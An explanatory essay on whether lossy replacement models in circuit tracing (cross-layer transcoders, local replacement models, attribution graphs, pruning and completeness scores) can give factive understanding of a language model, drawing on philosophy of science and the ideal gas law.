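# Factivity of understanding and lossy replacement models in circuit tracing

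## What does it mean to ask whether a simplified copy of a network gives understanding?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, produced a particular output. Researchers build a more readable substitute, called the replacement model, that imitates parts of the network they want to explain, called the original model. They then trace how the replacement model arrives at the output. The replacement model is a surrogate, which is anything people study in place of their real target. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method at Anthropic to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The imitation is imperfect, and they warn that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original.

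Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the early 2000s. Scientists explain the behaviour of gases, planets and markets with models they know to be partly false. Does a person who grasps such an explanation understand the thing itself, or only the model? Knowledge is "factive", meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know that it is. Philosophers disagree on whether understanding is also factive, and the answer affects what anyone can learn about a network from an imperfect copy of it.

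### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017.

1. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically thousands of them.
2. The vector at each token position goes through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so each position carries a running total from the first layer to the last. This running total is the residual stream.
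3. Inside each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position the model computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones (the attention pattern), and then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "The dog barked because it was hungry", attention at "it" can bring in information from "dog".
4. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) comes next and handles every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, puts each result through a nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to a vector of the original length. The values in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons.
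5. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (a logit), and the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, if x is the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + W_out · f(W_in · x′)

where f is the nonlinear function and W_in and W_out are the two matrices. The model also rescales the vector to a standard size before each step. This is normalization, and the formulas leave it out.

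Anyone who has the trained network can print every number in the computation, but the numbers come without meanings. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". A printout of every multiplication the model did to produce "DAG" would be complete and correct, but nobody could tell from it why the model produced those letters.

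*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes early work on image-recognition networks which suggested that some neurons stood for a single concept, such as red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of their values. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, which is enough to tell the concepts apart as long as few are active at once.

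For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A is the pair of values (1, 0), concept B is (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C is (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. We measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting the current values onto its arrow. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. If B and C are active together, the values add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for B and C are each 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works as long as concepts are rarely active together. But a person who watches only the first neuron sees its value change for all three concepts and cannot tell what it stands for.

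Larger components are no easier to read, since a whole MLP layer or attention head plays many unrelated roles. Circuit tracing therefore uses different units. Researchers train a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few of its many units active at any time. These units are called features, and researchers usually label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. The original model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers is the replacement model. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG". A person can follow these paths, but they are, in the first instance, paths through the replacement model.

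### Understanding, as against knowing and feeling

The printout of multiplications shows why philosophers separate understanding from knowing facts. A person could memorize all of it, and so know many truths about the network, without understanding anything about the acronym. The stock example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* is a student who memorizes facts from a textbook. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone can know that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding concerns how things depend on each other, and many philosophers tie it to an ability. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

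Philosophers disagree about how much of the inner workings a person must grasp to understand why something happened. Bradford Skow describes someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid, but has no idea how acid does that. He thinks she does not yet understand why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, since people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, and few of them know the chemistry. By Grimm's standard, "the text called for an acronym" may already count as some understanding of why the model produced "DAG". Circuit tracing aims for the more demanding kind of understanding that Skow requires, which includes how the text led the model to produce "DAG". An unfaithful surrogate puts that kind of understanding at risk.

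The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Grimm uses "subjective understanding" for a state between the feeling and full understanding, in which a person sees how a set of claims fits together coherently, whether or not the claims are true. A tidy diagram of well-labelled features can produce subjective understanding even if the original model works differently.

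Understanding-why concerns a particular event or fact, such as why the house burned down or why the model produced "DAG" for this text. Objectual understanding concerns a subject matter, such as politics, chemistry, or how a given model does arithmetic. Baumberger argues in *Types of understanding* that neither reduces to the other, while Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes a way to reduce objectual understanding to the explanatory kind. Truth seems to matter more for understanding-why. If someone believes that an arsonist burned down the house, and the cause was faulty wiring, it seems plain that this person does not understand why it burned down. Most authors accept that verdict, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The dispute over objectual understanding is much more open, because a person can be wrong about many details of chemistry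 and still understand it fairly well. Circuit tracing typically explains one output on one text, so it aims at understanding-why, where the demand for truth is stronger.

John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, which is what a person understands, from the vehicle, which is the representation she uses to understand it. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the streets, which are the object. A person can also study the map's colours and fonts and come to understand the map itself. In circuit tracing, the replacement model is meant to be the vehicle and the original model's behaviour the object, but it is easy to confuse the two. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) borrow the phrase "model of a model" for an explanation of a trained network. They argue that scientists cannot learn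 about the world the network learned from through such an explanation alone. The question about circuit tracing is a prior one, whether the explanation gives understanding even of the network.

### How much truth does understanding need?

Philosophers' answers fall into three groups.

- Factive accounts require that the content a person grasps be true. In the formula of Michael Strevens, which Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, quotes, scientific understanding of a phenomenon is the grasp of a correct explanation of it.
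- Quasi-factive accounts require that the central content be true, or true enough, and allow falsehoods at the periphery. Jonathan Kvanvig's view is of this type.
- Non-factive accounts allow falsehoods even among the central content. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, argues that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, since science gives understanding by way of models and distortions.

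Writers use the labels "factivist" and "quasi-factivist" differently. Elgin classes Kvanvig as a factivist in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while *Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, classes him as a quasi-factivist. Taylor cites Strevens under both labels. Some writers also use "quasi-factive" for the slightly different idea that a false model gives understanding through a true judgement about it, such as the judgement that it is approximately right.

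"False" is also too coarse a word for the different ways a model can go wrong. An omission misleads only if someone takes the account to be complete. A street map leaves out the trees, but nobody who reads it comes to believe that the streets have none. An approximation replaces the truth with something close to it, as in Greco's example of a person who says that it is three o'clock when it is 3:01. The statement is slightly off, and the error can be measured on a scale.

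An idealization is a deliberate distortion that serves some purpose. Michael Weisberg calls it "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". For example, the designer of an underground railway map knows that the tracks wind but draws them straight, with evenly spaced stations, so that passengers can see the order of the stops and where to change. The map is badly wrong about geography, but drawing the true curves would make it less useful to passengers. When a transcoder fails to reproduce part of an MLP layer's output, nobody chose that particular failure or introduced it for a purpose, so it isn't obvious that the failure counts as an idealization.

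### The ideal gas law

The standard example in this debate is the ideal gas law,

PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, N the number of its particles and k a constant of nature (Boltzmann's constant). Halve the volume at a steady temperature and the pressure doubles. The law itself makes no claim about how the particles behave. As Doyle and colleagues stress, the false assumption enters when physicists derive the law from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the bulk properties of matter by the behaviour of its particles.

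The derivation starts from a sum over all the states the gas could be in, with each state's energy E determining its weight:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT).

Now assume that the particles do not interact. The energy of the gas is then the sum of the particles' energies, so the sum Z splits into a product of N identical factors, one per particle. Each factor is proportional to V, because a particle in twice the volume has twice as many places to be. So Z is V^N times a factor that does not depend on V, and ln Z is N ln V plus a term that does not depend on V. Pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume, which is N/V, so P = NkT/V, the ideal gas law.

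Real gas particles attract each other at short range and repel each other when pushed closer still. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption that particles don't interact also conflicts with the rest of the theory, because without some interaction the gas would never settle into equilibrium, and its pressure and temperature would not be well defined.

At low pressure and high temperature none of this does much harm. The particles are far apart and fast, and the forces between them hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. At high pressure the particles' own bulk takes up a noticeable share of the container. At low temperature their mutual attraction begins to tell, and eventually the gas condenses into a liquid, for which PV = NkT has no room at all. The van der Waals equation,

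(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT,

corrects for both effects, with a for the attraction and b for the volume of the particles, and it holds over a wider range of conditions.

Physicists who use the simple derivation thus know which assumption is false and when its falsity stops mattering. People who trace circuits know that the replacement model differs from the original, but they have to find out where it differs and whether those differences affect the behaviour they want to explain. Suppose their account of "DAG" is correct about every feature and path in the replacement model. The original model may share only some of those steps. If so, does a person who grasps the account understand the original model's behaviour?

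## How is the replacement model built, and where does it depart from the original?

Researchers train a network to imitate the original model's MLP layers and put it in place of those layers. They then adjust the result to a single prompt (the text given to the model), draw a graph of what happens on that prompt, and simplify it. Each stage changes something or leaves something out, so each matters when judging whether the account of "DAG" applies to the original model.

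### Imitating one MLP layer

The transcoder is older than circuit tracing. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the method of tracing circuits through transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and they say two earlier groups had proposed transcoders but not explored them. The usual tool at the time was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a few active features. It describes what the state contains at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns one state into the next. A researcher connecting a feature before the layer to one after it still had to work through a very large number of neurons.

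A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the two b terms are learned constants. The formula has the same structure as the MLP layer: a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. But z is much longer than the layer's list of neurons, and on any token nearly all of z's entries are zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature. A feature's encoder vector (its row of W_enc) determines which inputs activate it. The feature then adds its decoder vector (its column of W_dec), scaled by its activation, to the output.

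Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to make this sum small:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first term is the squared difference between the two outputs, and the second is the total activation of all features. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

### Letting features write to later layers

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

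a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ).

JumpReLU takes a number, called the feature's preactivation, and returns it unchanged if it is above a threshold, or zero otherwise. With a threshold of 2, a preactivation of 1.9 gives 0 and one of 2.1 gives 2.1.

The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of all layers so far write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

At layer 3, for instance, the sum has three terms, one each for the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. Each layer has a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer, so the CLT for the small research model, which has 17 MLP layers, has 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices. The largest CLT for that model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active per token on average, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active.

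Ameisen and colleagues accept this drawback because a CLT makes the graphs shorter. In many language models the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep strengthening a piece of information for it to remain readable. Separate transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features, each activating the next. A CLT can instead use a single feature that writes to all of those layers. In their comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

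The original model has no such shortcuts. Its layer 3 MLP cannot add directly to the MLP output of layer 9. It can only change the residual stream, which layer 9 and the layers in between then read. The shortcut loses little if the layers in between only repeat the information, but if they also do something else with it, the graph can hide part of the original model's computation, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect for a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark.

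### What the training rewards

Two losses determine what the CLT learns. With y_ℓ for the original MLP output at layer ℓ, the reconstruction loss is

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

and the sparsity loss is

L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i),

where i runs over the features of layer ℓ, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all of feature i's decoder vectors strung together, and c is a constant.

Tanh is 0 at an input of 0 and levels off at 1. A feature with an input of 3 adds 0.995λ to the penalty, and raising the input to 6 adds less than 0.005λ more. A second feature with an input of 3 would add another 0.995λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, whatever their strength. The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder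 vectors to compensate.

The first loss rewards outputs close to the original's, layer by layer, on the training texts, and the second rewards producing them with few features. Neither has a term for how the original MLP layer computes its output. Suppose an MLP layer adds a certain vector whenever the text is in French, and nearly all the French in the training texts contains accented letters. A feature that responds to accents would then do almost as well on both losses as one that responds to French, and the difference would show only on French without accents.

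Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training texts could have learned a fundamentally different function. They hope to reduce this risk by training on a wide range of texts and by making the CLT match every layer's output instead of only the final answer, which leaves it fewer ways to reach that answer by a different computation. These choices cannot guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model works by the same mechanism as the original, so Ameisen and colleagues test for it afterwards.

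Training for an objective closer to what researchers want is also difficult. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports an attempt to optimize the "replacement score", the share of influence from prompt to output that runs through features instead of errors. The results were unstable and noisy, and the library uses reconstruction error as a proxy.

### The local replacement model

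At each layer, the replacement model uses the trained CLT to compute feature activations from its own residual stream and adds the reconstruction ŷ where the original would add its MLP output. Attention works as it does in the original. But the CLT was trained on the original model's internal states, and in the replacement model it receives states that its own earlier errors have changed. These errors can compound, and the replacement model's most likely next token often differs from the original's.

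To stay closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs, and its normalization denominators (the numbers by which normalization divides each vector).
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at the recorded values, so that the local replacement model uses these numbers instead of computing its own.
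3. At each layer and token position they calculate the error e = y − ŷ, the part of the MLP output that the features failed to reproduce, and add it back as a constant.

The outputs now match exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. In the first layer, the frozen attention moves the same information as in the original, so the features get the correct input. The layer then adds ŷ + e = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the original MLP output. The second layer therefore also gets the correct input, and the same holds for each later layer, up to the logits. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are computed for that input.

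The match would be just as exact with a useless CLT. If every feature were zero on every text, ŷ would be zero, e would equal y, and the constants would supply the whole output. So when the local replacement model also produces "DAG", this shows that the graph accounts for the right total, but it is no evidence that the model's features reach "DAG" in the way the original model does.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it near a chosen point. For example, the line 9 + 6(x − 3) approximates f(x) = x² near x = 3. Both give 9 at x = 3. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the function 9.61, but at 5 the line gives 21 and the function 25. Similarly, the local replacement model agrees with the original model on the prompt it was built for and diverges from it as the internal states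 change.

Comparing the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation is a little too generous. A Taylor approximation has the right slope by definition, so it stays accurate close to the point. The local replacement model always has the right value on the prompt, but how it responds to a small change depends on what the CLT has learned. It is more like a line through the point (3, 9) on the curve y = x², with an estimated slope. If the estimate is 5 instead of 6, the line is still exact at 3 but gives 9.5 at 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. The error is 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the line with the right slope.

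Frozen normalization causes a similar drift. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If an experimenter doubles the vector to (6, 8), the original model divides by 10 and gets (0.6, 0.8) again, while the local replacement model still divides by 5 and gets (1.2, 1.6). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the frozen computation stops being faithful when a change to the internal states would substantially alter these denominators.

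### Nodes and edges

Freezing makes it possible to split every effect into separate contributions, because the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's JumpReLU. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's preactivation is multiplication and addition.

The attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

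A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If both features sit at the same token position and no attention intervenes, w is the overlap (the dot product) between what the source writes and what the target's encoder vector picks up. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that this part of w is the same for every prompt, so only a_s depends on the text. For routes through attention, w also includes the frozen attention weights, which do depend on the prompt.

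Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4. The last position attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.5, and what arrives there overlaps with the encoder vector of a "say D" feature by 0.6. If this is the only route, w is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

A feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

If "say D" also receives 2.0 from other features, 0.3 from token nodes and −0.5 from error nodes, its preactivation is 3.0. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active and its activation is also 3.0. This account is complete for the local replacement model, but it does not show whether the original model has anything that corresponds to "say D", or whether "Digital" affects it in this way.

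### What an error node leaves open

Suppose one number in an MLP layer's output is 10. Three features supply 5, 2.5 and 1, which makes 8.5, and the error node supplies the remaining 1.5. If a later feature takes this number as input with a weight of 0.4, it receives 3.4 from the features and 0.6 from the error node.

The graph shows the layer and token position where the 1.5 arises, and how much it contributes to each later node. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what caused it. The original model computed the 1.5 from the layer's input, just as it computed the 8.5. The 1.5 may come from a concept the CLT has no feature for, from many small inaccuracies, or from an effect of 4 and another of −2.5 that partly cancel. If "Digital" contributed to it, the graph has no edge for that contribution and is inaccurate about how much "Digital" matters.

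The reader also cannot tell how the error of 1.5 would change on another prompt. Suppose changing one word lowers the original's output from 10 to 4 and the features' share from 8.5 to 3.5. The error is now 0.5, but a local replacement model built for the old prompt still adds 1.5 and outputs 5. Nor does the 8.5 mean that the features capture 85 percent of the mechanism, since they may produce that amount for different reasons than the original does.

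Error nodes can also block an explanation entirely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed active features related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace them back to anything in the request.

### The missing account of attention

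Attention determines which earlier positions to take information from and what information to carry over. The graph covers only the second. An edge can show that information from "Digital" reached the end of the prompt, but the graph treats the attention pattern that brought it there as given.

For some prompts, the attention pattern is most of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Small transformers are known to solve such tasks with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Barez and colleagues describe how an earlier head adds information about each token to the position that follows it. The position of "Sally" therefore carries the information that "Aunt" came before, so the induction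 head at the second "Aunt" can find it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows edges from "Sally" features to features that promote "Sally", but not why the model attended to "Sally".

In another example, the model has to choose the year World War II ended from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B". In the graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" promotes that answer, but the graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They conclude that the model makes the choice through attention patterns, but the details remain conjecture.

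The same gap affects the acronym example, where "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works mainly by changing where the model attends. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and they report many other prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless".

Researchers have begun to work on explaining attention. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source implementation of the method, points to work that adds features for attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, has announced a tool that includes attention in the graph. *CLT-Forge* still freezes attention patterns and lists explaining them as future work.

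### Features that stay silent

The graph normally shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something kept it inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known people suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, and inactive features have no nodes in the graph.

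Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of features.

### From the full graph to a readable diagram

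Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, which means that they remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. They drop the signs of all edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Each number is then the share of a node's input that comes from a given source. With A for the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of any length is

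B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct edges, A² paths of two steps, and so on. If a "say DAG" feature supplies 80 percent of the output's input, and "say D" supplies half of the input of "say DAG", then "say D" has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 along that path.

By default, they keep the most influential nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary. For another acronym, a threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, compared with 55 at the default. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong inputs that cancel each other both count as influential.

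Researchers then group features with similar roles into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they are grouped into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues do this grouping by hand because none of the automated methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that automates the grouping.

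Grouping features into supernodes makes a diagram look more orderly than the features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a box labeled "say during" would stand for a collection of narrower features. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Their published diagrams also leave out some parts that the computation needs but that the researchers consider boring, such as features for "this is a math problem".

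Researchers label a feature by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes, and they usually find one. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable in a blind test that also included 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. But a label based on a recognizable pattern can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found mistakes in their own labels for arithmetic features, which can be tested on every pair of numbers up to 99. They had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. They expect labels to be worse for features related to refusal, where no such complete test exists.

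### The departures compared

The table sorts these departures into omissions, approximations and distortions. A distortion puts something false in place of the truth. The category of some departures depends on how the model is used. For example, a frozen attention pattern is correct on the prompt it came from, where only an explanation of the pattern is missing, but it can be false if someone changes the prompt or the internal states. Freezing, pruning and shortcuts are deliberate, unlike reconstruction errors and wrong labels.

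| Departure | Kind | Do researchers know where it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Approximation by the features; the constant that fills the gap is an omission, since its cause is missing | Yes, by layer, position and size, but not what it contains |
| Frozen attention | Omission on the prompt itself; distortion once the pattern would change | Yes, in every attention layer, but not always whether it matters for a given prompt |
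| Frozen normalization | Exact on the prompt itself; approximation for small changes, distortion for large ones | Yes, at every normalization step |
| Cross-layer shortcuts | Distortion of the order of steps | In part: they can see which features write to several layers, but not which steps of the original this hides |
| Pruning | Omission | Yes, since they can go back to the full graph |
| Inactive features left out | Omission | In part: they know that all inactive features are missing, but not which ones matter |
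| Coarse labels | Approximation if the label is roughly right; distortion if it is wrong | Mostly no, except where they can test every input, as in arithmetic |

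## How much of the original model's computation is missed?

Reconstruction error is the only departure in the table that researchers routinely measure. They measure it at each layer, in the replacement model's answers, and in the graph for a single prompt. The results differ widely because these methods measure different things. For the largest CLT of the small research model, the shortfall is about 12 percent per layer, 50 percent in the answers, and 39 percent in one example graph.

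### The error at each layer

The most direct test compares the CLT's reconstruction with the original MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error, averaged over all layers, of about 11.5 percent for the small research model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the largest CLT they trained for each.

Normalized error is usually the squared length of the error vector divided by the squared length of the true output, so a CLT whose features never activate would score 100 percent. Squaring makes the errors look smaller than they are. At 11.5 percent, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the output (√0.115 ≈ 0.34), and at 21.7 percent it is nearly half as long (√0.217 ≈ 0.47).

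The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku does worse even though it has three times as many features and uses more of them per token. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to CLTs having too few features to cover every concept the model might represent. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the more capable model and presumably represents more concepts.

The size of an error is also a poor measure of how much it matters. Suppose an MLP output is (10, 0.5), and later layers use only the second number to choose between "DAG" and "DAC". A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a normalized error of 0.25/100.25, or about 0.25 percent, but loses the information that decides the answer. A reconstruction of (7, 0.5) keeps that information, even though its normalized error is 9/100.25, or about 9 percent.

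### The replacement model's own answers

Researchers can test how the errors affect the output by running the replacement model without adding the errors back and checking whether its most likely next token matches the original's. Ameisen and colleagues did this with short passages from the Pile, a public collection of texts, excluding its books. They picked passages at random but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence, to filter out what they call "boring" tokens. One passage, apparently from a patent, ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The largest CLT for the small model gave the same top token as the original on 50 percent of these prompts.

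An agreement rate of 50 percent is far above chance, since a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. It also doesn't mean that the CLT misses half of the computation, because an error in any one layer can change the final answer. If each of the 17 MLP layers independently had a 96 percent chance of leaving the answer intact, the chance that all of them did would be 0.96^17, or about 50 percent. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows that 50 percent agreement is compatible with fairly good layers.

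The choice of prompts also affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues made the test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original model is confident. If the model gives "coupled" a probability of 40 percent and "connected" 38 percent, a tiny error is enough to swap their order, whereas a token with 99 percent would remain the top prediction despite a much larger error. They also left out every prompt that the original model gets wrong. Mistakes are often what people most want explained, but the 50 percent doesn't measure how often the replacement model repeats them.

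### Two scores for a single graph

The agreement rate does not apply directly to an attribution graph, because the local replacement model includes the errors and so always gives the original model's output. The relevant measure for a graph is how much of the influence on that output comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both based on the shares used for pruning, in which the inputs to each node add up to 1.

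The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each feature's and output's direct input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. This average gives more weight to nodes that have more influence on the output.

Suppose the output draws 75 percent of its input from a feature and 25 percent from an error node. The feature in turn draws 80 percent of its input from the prompt and 20 percent from another error node. The replacement score is

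0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The remaining 0.4 consists of 0.25 from the error node next to the output and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 from the error node behind the feature.

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.75, which is its influence on the output:

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.75) = 1.35 / 1.75 ≈ 0.77.

Completeness is higher because it averages 0.75 and 0.8, while the replacement score multiplies them. The gap grows with path length. In a seven-step chain where each node draws 90 percent of its input from the one before and the rest from an error node, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9^7, or about 0.48.

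Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example in which the small model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". These figures describe one pair of graphs for one prompt:

| Graph | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly the same, so the typical node is about equally well explained in both graphs. Most of the difference in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. As a rough estimate, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length given earlier (2.3 and 3.7 steps) gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the actual replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different comparison, so this is only a plausibility check.

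They also calculated average scores over 260 passages from the Pile. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT again improved the scores most. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

But the CLT has shorter paths because of its cross-layer shortcuts, so part of its advantage in the replacement score comes from a design choice that makes it less like the original model. Someone who chose between two replacement models by this score alone might choose the less faithful one.

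The scores also ignore the signs of the edges. Suppose features raise a token's logit by 6 and an error node lowers it by 2. The features' share is 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent, even though they contribute 6 to a net effect of 4. Without the error node, the net effect would be 50 percent larger.

Neither score measures what the graph leaves out about attention. A graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt could score perfectly on both and still not explain why the model attended to "Sally".

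### What pruning costs

Both scores also work for pruned graphs if the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

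Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12, to 0.70, while going from 137 to 236 nodes raises it by only 0.04, to 0.87. A few nodes therefore carry much of the influence, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Whether 55 or 236 nodes make the better explanation depends on how much a reader can take in.

The diagrams that most people see, like the one for "DAG", are smaller than even the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the computation these diagrams account for, because the diagrams intentionally leave out "boring" features. Readers therefore can't tell how much the "DAG" diagram omits, as they could if it came with a completeness score such as 0.70.

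### When the features hardly cover a prompt

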